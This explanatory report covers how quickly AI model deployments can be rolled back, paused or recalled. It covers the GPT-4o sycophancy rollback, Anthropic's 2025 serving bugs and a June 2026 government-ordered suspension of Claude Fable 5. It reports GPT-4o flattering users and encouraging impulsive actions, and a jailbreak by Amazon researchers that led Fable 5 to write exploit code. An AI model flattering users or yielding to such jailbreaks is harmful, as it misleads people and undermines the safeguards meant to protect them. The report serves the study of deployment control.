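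Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning update replicas without restarting them. During training, some GPUs adjust the weights while others run the model to produce new attempts, and the second group needs the latest weights after every step. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes how replicas of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, pause, receive new weights in place and resume. Transferring the weights through disk took several minutes, a standard network broadcast took 53 seconds, and sending each GPU only the part it needed took 7.2 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025), a tool from the AI company Perplexity, did a similar transfer from 256 training GPUs to 128 others in 1.3 seconds.

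Such transfers need not take much longer on more machines. In benchmarks of *Checkpoint Engine*, a tool published by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, updating Kimi K2 took 14 seconds on 16 GPUs and 16 seconds on 256. Moonshot puts the time across thousands of GPUs at about 20 seconds. If a company could update a public service this quickly, it would hardly need to update the machines in batches, since few customers would mind a single 20-second pause.

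Rolling back still faces several obstacles. The replacement has to fit the existing memory layout, which is plausible for two versions of one model but not for two different models. Machines may also arrange the same weights differently. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends 260 GB of weights over the network in about 0.7 seconds, but most of the work is in gathering, converting and loading them. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) found that many transfer methods slow down as the number of replicas grows, because the receivers choose their sources without coordination and overload some of them. With 16 replicas, one optimized method took 34 times as long as theirs.

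These systems also work inside training clusters, where all the machines share a fast network and a failed update loses some training time. None of the experiments covers a public service spread over several continents. A replica updated in place while writing an answer would also finish it with different weights from the ones it started with. An operator could let those answers finish or discard them before the update. Operators would find it harder to give up watching a small batch of replicas before updating the rest, and a company that has just released a faulty version has good reason to want that check.

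### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model took much longer than any of these loading times. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, a figure from the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

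OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It spent the weekend monitoring early use and users' reactions. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt change was quick because it required no new weights. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary by the software developer Willison (2025), describes it as a temporary fix. It could have done little more because, as former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin pointed out, once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and an operator can't switch it off like a feature (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025).

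The rollback reached free users before paying users. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday, April 29, in which Sam Altman wrote that the rollback had started "last night" and was complete for free users. Paying users would follow, "hopefully later today". Fortune places the post on Tuesday afternoon. For part of that day, paying users therefore still had the faulty version after it had been withdrawn from free users. OpenAI doesn't mention this order in its account or give a reason for it.

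The Decoder reported that some business customers were also exposed, because the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using. OpenAI was recommending the GPT-4.1 series instead to developers who wanted a more stable model.

OpenAI attributed the 24 hours to the need "to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues across the deployment", which suggests a deliberately gradual change. The batch formula gives a similar figure, 25 hours, for f = 2 percent and t = 30 minutes, but OpenAI published neither value and many other pairs fit equally well, so the match does not confirm the formula. For example, batches of 10 percent, with more than two hours to load and watch each one, would also take a day.

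OpenAI served the faulty version for about five days, from Thursday to Tuesday. The rollback took one of those days, and OpenAI used most of the rest to notice the problem and decide what to do. Even with an instant rollback, users would have had the sycophantic model for about four days.

OpenAI also knew about the problem before it decided to roll back the update. By Saturday, April 26, The Decoder had quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as admitting that the model "glazes too much" (slang for excessive flattery) and promising a fix. The rollback began about two days later. OpenAI had at first expected to improve the update, and it took the weekend to judge that the problem was bad enough to withdraw the update instead.

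### Why the tests before launch missed the fault

Before updating ChatGPT, OpenAI runs automated evaluations of abilities such as mathematics and coding, safety evaluations, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Staff also talk to the model. OpenAI reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The launch process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

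The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model that flatters them will do well in a test of what they like. The same preference probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, it said it believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself.

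The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. OpenAI also tested for faults such as deception, but used those tests mainly to track progress. Willison concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was overriding testers' impressions on the basis of automated scores and A/B tests. That criticism is fair, but a company that stopped every update that a tester found slightly odd would release very few. OpenAI now treats such faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment, and it promised to add a test for sycophancy.

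The same gap limits automatic rollback. An alarm can detect error messages and slow answers, but a flattering reply arrives on time and without an error message. With such an alarm, SageMaker would have treated the update as successful after a one-hour baking period and moved on to the next batch.

OpenAI's experience can't be generalized very far. It ran the service itself and changed one product, so it needed no cloud partner's cooperation. It also had an older version ready that people had been using until the previous week. It could bring back an older model when it wanted to, as it did that August when it returned GPT-4o to paying users in five days, by the dates Willison (2025) recorded. A developer whose older version had a serious fault of its own would not have this option. We also can't infer from the 24-hour figure how fast OpenAI could have acted in an emergency, since it chose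 a pace that protected the stability of the service. The account of what happened inside the company is OpenAI's own, although Altman's posts and press reports from that week support the dates.

### Anthropic's repairs of August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, Claude, which runs on several kinds of chip and is served through several companies, gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three separate faults in the software around the models. The weights were sound, so Anthropic had to repair or roll back code and settings while the machines kept serving the same model.

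One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. Another, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU accelerators, occasionally caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The last was new code for choosing each token, which exposed a hidden error in the TPU compiler that could sometimes make the model drop the most probable token.

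| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, from August 5 | Fix deployed September 4, complete by September 16 | Complete by September 16 | Complete by September 18 |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers, from August 25 | Rolled back September 2 | Not affected | Not affected |
| Token-choosing code, from August 25 or 26 | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not affected | Not affected |

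Anthropic also rolled back the token-choosing code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had been unable to reproduce the fault there. It did not give a date for that rollback. The Opus 3 rollback came eight days after Haiku 3.5's because engineers saw the problem in Haiku first and only later noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same cause. Undoing the change for every model on September 4 would have spared Opus 3 users those eight days, but it might also have removed code that was working properly on other models.

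The routing fix took 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI, and 14 to reach all of Bedrock. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. Each needs its own optimizations, and the company requires answers of equal quality from all of them, so engineers have to validate any infrastructure change on every platform and configuration. Commentators cited in InfoQ's report on the postmortem, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), also singled out the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

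Partners probably add to the delay, since Anthropic can't itself change the replicas on Bedrock. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 14 days went to testing, waiting for a partner or ordinary scheduling. There was also little reason to hurry on the partner channels, because misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI, compared with 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. The fix therefore spread at an unhurried pace, and the two weeks it took don't show how fast a fix could spread. An operator that only refuses requests can skip the loading and most of the testing, which helps explain why Claude Fable 5 disappeared from every channel so much faster in June 2026.

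The variety of platforms delayed the diagnosis too. The faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. But because the platforms were separate, two of the three faults never reached Bedrock or Vertex AI customers.

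A rollback requires many routing changes, and the misrouting fault shows how such a change can go wrong. The fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when Anthropic made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Because the routing was "sticky", a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. During a rollback in batches, sticky routing could keep some users on the faulty version until the operator drained the last replica that held it.

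Outsiders had trouble telling when the repairs were complete. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status record of the incident, listed the routing fault as resolved and the fix as rolled out. The postmortem gives September 16 as the completion date for the same service, though most of the effect may well have ended on September 4, with only a small part continuing after that. Anthropic closed the incident on September 17, but the postmortem gives September 18 as the completion date for Bedrock, which the status record did not cover. The postmortem is itself dated September 17, so the Bedrock date was either a forecast or added later. A Bedrock customer relying on the status page could not have known whether the replicas answering its requests had changed.

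## How Claude Fable 5 was cut off on every channel in June 2026

In September 2025, Anthropic took about two weeks to get one routing fix onto all its channels. On June 12, 2026, it received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and users had lost access to Claude Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. This time Anthropic and its partners only had to refuse requests, which they already had the means to do.

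### Refusing requests while the weights stay in place

An operator blocks a model by adding a rule at the entry point that returns an error for any request whose model name is on a list of blocked names. Deleting the rule restores service.

The list of blocked names has to include every name that leads to the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners. Blocking only the name "Fable 5" would have left Mythos 5 running.

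Willison (2026), in *13th June 2026*, recorded the cut-off with a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API about once a minute. The last answer arrived at 9:57:59 p.m. ET, and the next request returned an error at 9:59:00. The last two answers had taken four or five seconds each, but the error took one, which fits a refusal at the entry point, before any replica did any work. The error was a 404 ("not found"), with a message to use Opus 4.8.

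An operator can also take the model off the menus where people choose one. GitHub did this by accident on June 17 in Copilot, its coding assistant, which offers models from several developers. The incident was unrelated to the government's order. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026), an invalid configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier chat models unavailable in every region for 69 minutes. Some models disappeared from the menu, and others returned "model not available" when a user selected them. GitHub ended the incident by reversing the change. One setting can therefore remove a model worldwide and restore it. But taking a model off a menu doesn't stop software that calls it by name, so the operator still needs the refusal rule.

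When a partner runs the replicas, the partner has to block access. The government had addressed its order to Anthropic, which could not block access on Bedrock by itself. AWS could do so by withdrawing the permissions it had given to accounts at launch. In a notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to "revoke access" for all users in all regions.

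Resellers can block the model too. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* says that this reseller returned an error and made its routing software skip the model on both available routes, Anthropic and Bedrock, leaving no alternative. The error code was 410, which normally means that something is permanently gone, although LLM Gateway called the suspension temporary. It attributed the suspension to "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic". Vercel, another reseller, cited the government's directive in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* and told customers that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

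An operator can send the caller an answer from a fallback model instead of an error. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that new requests "quietly fell back" to Opus 4.8, and The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a similar account, though both are second-hand. Willison's API requests got an error that recommended Opus 4.8, and he would have had to change the model name himself. All three accounts are compatible if Anthropic's apps switched models automatically and its API did not, but neither publication specifies which channels made the switch.

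### From the launch to the order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. InfoQ reported that Fable 5 was available that day through Anthropic's API, AWS, Microsoft Foundry and other channels. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list it under the same date. GitHub (2026) announced a gradual rollout in ten Copilot products, including its website, its phone app and tools for several code editors. Access had to end in all of these places three days later.

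The events that led to the order began on Thursday evening, June 11, when Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

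An Anthropic source gave Axios a different account of Friday, in which the government called at 1 p.m. ET and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., and the models stayed up. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios puts it at about 5:30 and names the White House as the sender, but a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

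Anthropic then posted a notice on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12 (00:50 UTC on June 13), according to the copy on the outage-tracking service IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS's notice followed at 9:26 p.m., a time that also appears in *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) on Pingoru, another outage tracker. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) copies a notice from Netlify, a web-hosting company that resells access to models through a gateway.

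| Time (ET) | Event | Time from the written order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, by an Anthropic source's account | 4 h 21 min before | Axios |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order | 0 | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts its status notice | 3 h 29 min | IsDown |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works for Willison in claude.ai and Claude Code | 3 h 40 min | Willison |
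| 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts its notice for all regions | 4 h 5 min | IsDown |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's API requests begin to fail | 4 h 38 min | Willison |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access | About 4 h 40 min | Axios |
| June 13, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify posts its notice | 11 h 4 min | Pingoru |

### When each channel stopped

The notices don't establish when each channel stopped serving the model. Anthropic announced at 8:50 p.m. that it had suspended access, but Willison still got responses from its API for more than an hour after that. Netlify wrote that requests to Fable 5 were already failing, so its customers had lost the model before the notice, perhaps six hours before. AWS told customers what Anthropic had asked it to do, but not when the last region stopped responding.

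Willison's test is better evidence because he was calling the model himself. But he used one account and timed the cutoff to the minute on only one channel. If Anthropic blocked accounts in groups, other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Axios' estimate of about 10 p.m. at least suggests that his experience was not unusual.

The technical work probably took up only a small part of the 4 hours and 38 minutes. According to Willison, the change from answers to errors took at most about a minute. Before that, Anthropic had to decide how to comply, tell its partners and write a public statement. It was also still arguing with the administration. Axios reported that chief executive Dario Amodei and other staff spoke with the administration after learning that the export rules were coming. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the delay, so we can't tell how long compliance would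 have taken if the company had agreed with the order.

On June 12, GitHub added a note to its launch announcement saying it had suspended Fable 5 across all Copilot products, "effective today", but it gave no hour. Google Cloud's release notes go from the launch of Fable 5 on June 9 to a new way of fine-tuning Gemini on June 15, without mentioning a suspension. A customer who checked those notes in mid-June would have found Fable 5 listed as available, though the omission isn't evidence that Google kept serving the model.

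The evidence for Microsoft's own services is second-hand. The State of AI reports that Foundry lost Fable 5 along with the other channels, and HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a consultant's page dated June 15, describes the model's removal from Microsoft's office software. Microsoft kept promoting Claude, and on June 29, while Fable 5 was still suspended, it announced that Claude in Foundry was ready for general use, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Since Anthropic runs Fable 5 for Foundry customers, it could have refused their requests without waiting for Microsoft. On the version of Google Cloud where Google runs the replicas, Anthropic would have needed Google's help, as it needed AWS's for Bedrock.

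Anthropic's statement also doesn't cover whether it drained the replicas, letting them finish replies in progress, or cut those replies off. The State of AI and The Executive Brief both report that sessions in progress failed, but customers would have described either case that way. In a chat, each new message is a separate request with the earlier conversation attached, and an agent sends a new request after every search or command. A block at the entry point therefore ends a session at its next step, even if the current reply finishes.

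Customers had a practical reason to want exact times. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when access ended and which model replaced Fable 5, and to find out whether a vendor might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). For most channels, the public notices gave the date access ended but not the hour.

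### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

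Online services can usually tell roughly where a user is from the internet address, and sometimes where the user's bank is. Anthropic already barred access from within China. But location is a poor guide to nationality. A Canadian engineer in Seattle and an American at the next desk have similar internet addresses and may share an employer's account. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to check identity documents from a very large number of people, since it describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions. Because the order applied at once, even a plan to readmit Americans would have required suspending everyone until the checks were complete.

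API access is even harder to divide by nationality, because a key identifies a company, not the person typing. When a customer asks a question through a reseller, the cloud operator sees the reseller's credentials but can't tell who the customer is. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could also apply to foreign employees who use the model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic's business customers would then have had to know the nationality of the person behind each request, and many had no system for that either.

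However, access can be granted by organization. Two weeks later, the government approved a list of US organizations that could use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had no such approval on June 12, so serving a company with foreign staff risked breaking the order.

The full halt was also close to what officials had wanted earlier that day. According to the Anthropic source, officials demanded in the 1 p.m. call that the company take both models down completely. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. It is unclear whether the officials who drafted the order expected it to cause a full halt.

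### The dispute over Amazon's report

Anthropic and the government agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. A method for doing this is called a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic took it seriously enough.

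The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic whose cloud service sold Fable 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials on Thursday. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests for that purpose or on its own initiative. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

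The officials' case rests partly on the model's capability. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models on the market as national security threats because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. On this view, a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than the same flaw in a weaker model because it gave access to greater capabilities. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence there was for this. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

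Officials were also unhappy with how Anthropic responded. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access.

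Anthropic disputes both the danger and the process. It says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to be mainly asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It says the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It also says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, working with Anthropic before the launch, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and that no tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also argues that if narrow jailbreaks were grounds for withdrawing a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

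In a later comparison by Anthropic, several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, as described in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older Claude model, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems need to ask.

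The comparison is strong evidence that an attacker who could get the same help from Haiku 4.5 gained little from this use of Fable 5. It doesn't show that the safeguards were sound, because they let through a request they were meant to stop. Anthropic's answer is that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a narrow jailbreak lets through only those and the dangerous ones stay blocked. Whether that reassures anyone depends on how confident they are that a slightly changed version of the jailbreak wouldn't let through dangerous requests too. Officials had about a day to judge this, while Anthropic's review of the report with them took more than two weeks.

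Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, whose product was at issue. The company chose the models for the comparison and ran the tests. In its first statement, it mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until its second account, after the controls had ended. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If its account is accurate, that is a notable concession from the department that issued the order.

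The two accounts of whether Anthropic refused to cooperate conflict less than they seem to. The company's source says it had heard nothing about a national security threat before it received the 90-minute deadline, while officials describe hours of talks that began early on Friday. They may disagree about what those talks covered. But neither side claims that Anthropic offered to withdraw the model, and Amodei argued in the calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Some observers suspected that the order had another motive, because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

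Anthropic eventually made a fix, a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This supports the officials' claim that a fix was possible, but not their view of the danger. It is still unclear how long a voluntary pause would have lasted, because the 18 days between the order and the end of the controls included negotiation as well as engineering.

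The two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might well score high on the others, because asking a model to find and fix flaws in some code takes little skill and many people would think of it. A shared scale would therefore have made the argument in June clearer, but might not have ended it.

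### The uneven return

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On June 26, the government approved its return to a set of US organizations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, but anyone could sign up for it, while the government could approve the users of Mythos 5 by name.

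The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 worldwide on its own platform and apps from July 1, and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". It confirmed on July 1 that access to both models was back. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days before the suspension, which lasted almost 19 days.

Bedrock may have resumed serving Fable 5, at least in part, before Anthropic's own service did. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy that resells Claude, called the model on Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on July 1 and got a response. It was then 2:50 a.m. in New York and still June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

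Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a partly restored channel. AWS listed the model in five regions (Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo), up from two on June 10, but no longer listed Stockholm, one of the original two. The US profile, which spreads requests over the three American regions, worked when Classmethod called it from Northern Virginia.

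The global profile was also on the list, but Classmethod could not get an answer through it. Three attempts from Northern Virginia ended in an internal server error, and a call from Tokyo failed with an error about data-retention settings. Calls to Mantle, Bedrock's second endpoint, failed in all five regions with a message that the model did not exist. Classmethod could not identify the causes. Some parts of the service may not have reopened yet, but the Tokyo error could equally have come from the tester's own settings. Classmethod had not tried Mantle before the suspension, so its test can't show whether the model had ever been available there. A model can therefore be on an operator's list and still fail on the route that a customer's software uses.

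Reopening a model takes more work than blocking it, because the operator needs loaded replicas behind every route it opens. After almost three weeks, it may have given some of the accelerators to other models. AWS hasn't explained the order in which it restored access, so this is only a possible reason for the gaps. Anthropic also limited use on its own service at first. Until July 7, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

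Resellers and other partners restored access at different times. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, announced on July 1 that Vercel was offering the model again. GitHub announced the same day that the model was back in Copilot. TraeAI (2026) copied GitHub's post with the time 8:32 p.m. but no time zone. Google was slower than some of the others, by its own account. In an undated post on Google Cloud's developer forum, it announced that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, was available and that Fable 5 would be "returning soon".

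Status records were as unreliable about Fable 5's return as about its cut-off. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on June 15, after two days and an hour, although the model stayed suspended for another 16 days. Netlify may have meant only that it had nothing more to do, but a customer's monitoring software would have shown the problem as over.

The restored service differed slightly from the original. Vercel told its users that Fable 5 was the same model as before June 12, with updated safety classifiers. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, so a request that Fable 5 answered on June 10 could get an answer from Opus 4.8 in July.

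## Copies of the weights held by cloud partners, customers and the public

Bedrock was answering some requests to Fable 5 within about a day after the government's controls ended, so AWS had probably kept the weights throughout the suspension. Nobody needed to remove them, because AWS had agreed to refuse requests. But an operator that still has the weights can restart the model at any time. A developer that wants to rule this out has to get the copies removed, and how likely it is to succeed depends on who has them.

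| Who has the copy | What the developer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, on rented servers | Stop the replicas and delete the file | The landlord's word that it has made no copy |
| A partner cloud, for its own model service | Ask, and withhold future models | The partner has to stop the replicas and delete the file |
| A customer, in a private installation | Refuse to renew the license, if it built in a license that expires | The customer's cooperation for everything else |
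| The public, after publication | Take down its own download page | Everyone who downloaded the file would have to delete it |
| A thief | Very little | Police and courts, if anyone can find the thief |

### Rented servers

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft on computing over the coming years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the company's filing for its stock market launch. Many of the machines that run Claude therefore belong to other companies. Wherever Anthropic runs the replicas itself on rented servers, it chooses the software and holds the passwords, so it can stop the replicas and delete the weights much as if it owned the machines.

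The cloud provider has the hardware, so its technicians could remove a disk or read a machine's memory. Encryption protects the weights on the disk. Protecting them in memory is harder, because accelerators need the weights in readable form to calculate with them. Unless the hardware has special protection for its memory, the developer has to trust the provider's rules and staff.

### Inside a partner's model service

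On Bedrock, the developer gives up control of the deployed copy. According to *Data protection*, part of AWS's guide to Bedrock, once a developer delivers a model, the Bedrock team makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in a Model Deployment Account. AWS has one of these accounts for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs the accounts, and developers have no access to them. AWS doesn't mention weights in this description or specify which of its staff can read them. But the software can't answer a request without the weights, so the machines that run it must be able to load them.

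The arrangement protects customers, because an Anthropic employee can't open the Bedrock logs and read what a bank has been asking Claude. It also prevents the employee from stopping a replica there, deleting the weights or counting the copies. Fable 5 is a partial exception for the logs, because customers have to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which requires 30 days' retention. Anthropic can therefore learn something about how people use the model on Bedrock, but it still has no access to the machines.

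Outsiders can't easily work out even how many copies exist. AWS lists the regions from which customers may call Fable 5, but the list doesn't show where AWS stores the weights. A region that isn't on the list could hold a copy to serve forwarded traffic or as a reserve.

To halt a model on Bedrock, the developer sends AWS a request. Someone at AWS has to be on duty to receive it and confirm that it is genuine, because a forged request would be an easy way to take a competitor's product offline. AWS then decides whether to comply, applies the block or the deletion in every region and reports back. In June 2026 it did this within hours. The developer has no technical way to skip any of these steps.

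Google is in the same position with the version of Claude that it manages. Google and AWS also set their own dates for retiring old models, so either can keep a model in service on a different timetable from Anthropic's. AWS's *Model lifecycle* tells Bedrock customers that only the dates on AWS's own model card count, even if the developer has published others. Foundry, where Anthropic runs the replicas, follows Anthropic's schedule. This difference may explain why Anthropic lists Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 as deprecated but available in the version that Google manages, and lists none of the three for Foundry or the Claude Platform on AWS. However, those two services may never have offered all three models, and planned retirements don't show what would happen in an emergency.

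### What the public terms cover

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* for business customers describe Bedrock as "hosted and managed" by Amazon and Vertex AI as hosted and managed by Google. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for both platforms and warns that changes to them may materially affect customers' use of Claude. The terms contain no clause on suspending a model at a partner or deleting its weights. Such duties would belong in Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google, since these terms are between Anthropic and its customers.

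To be useful in an emergency, an agreement with a partner must specify how quickly the partner has to act, whom the developer should call, and whether the partner may refuse because it has promised its own customers that the model will stay available. It must also specify whether deletion includes backups, who may verify the deletion, and what happens to derivatives. Under Anthropic's fine-tuning terms, the data a customer supplies remains the customer's content, but the terms do not cover what happens to the fine-tuned model if Anthropic withdraws the base model.

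Without a clear duty, a partner's decision will depend partly on its interests. Hindustan Times reports that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The figure does not show how much came from weights that partners hold, since Anthropic runs the replicas for some of these sales itself. The clouds keep a fee, so a halt costs them money as well as annoying their customers. But Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic and will want Anthropic's next model, so it also has reason to cooperate. Anthropic's filing also describes the three companies as competitors that could favor their own models, and a company with a rival product may not mind withdrawing Claude.

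### Copies that customers run themselves

When a customer has its own copy of a model, the cloud company's controls may not work either, even if the copy is on the cloud company's machines. For example, a company that wants to restrict its employees' use of DeepSeek-R1, an openly published Chinese model, can set a policy for all its AWS accounts. The policy will cover DeepSeek models that employees deploy through the Bedrock and SageMaker catalogs, but AWS cautions that these controls do not apply to DeepSeek models that someone has imported into Bedrock or runs directly on rented servers. On a rented server, requests to the model don't pass through an AWS entry point where AWS could block them.

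The developer has less control over a private installation in the customer's own building. A contract may require the customer to stop running the model on request, and most customers would probably comply. To recall the model without relying on the customer, the developer has to build the means of doing so into the copy before handing it over.

### How a developer could recall a copy with a key

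The usual idea is to send the weights in encrypted form and keep the key, a short secret number that turns the file back into usable weights. Anyone may then hold the file, but nobody can run the model without the key. The developer's problem is to give the key to the customer's machine without giving it to the customer. Some recent processors and accelerators have a protected mode that makes this possible, by shutting even the machine's own administrator out of part of its memory. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

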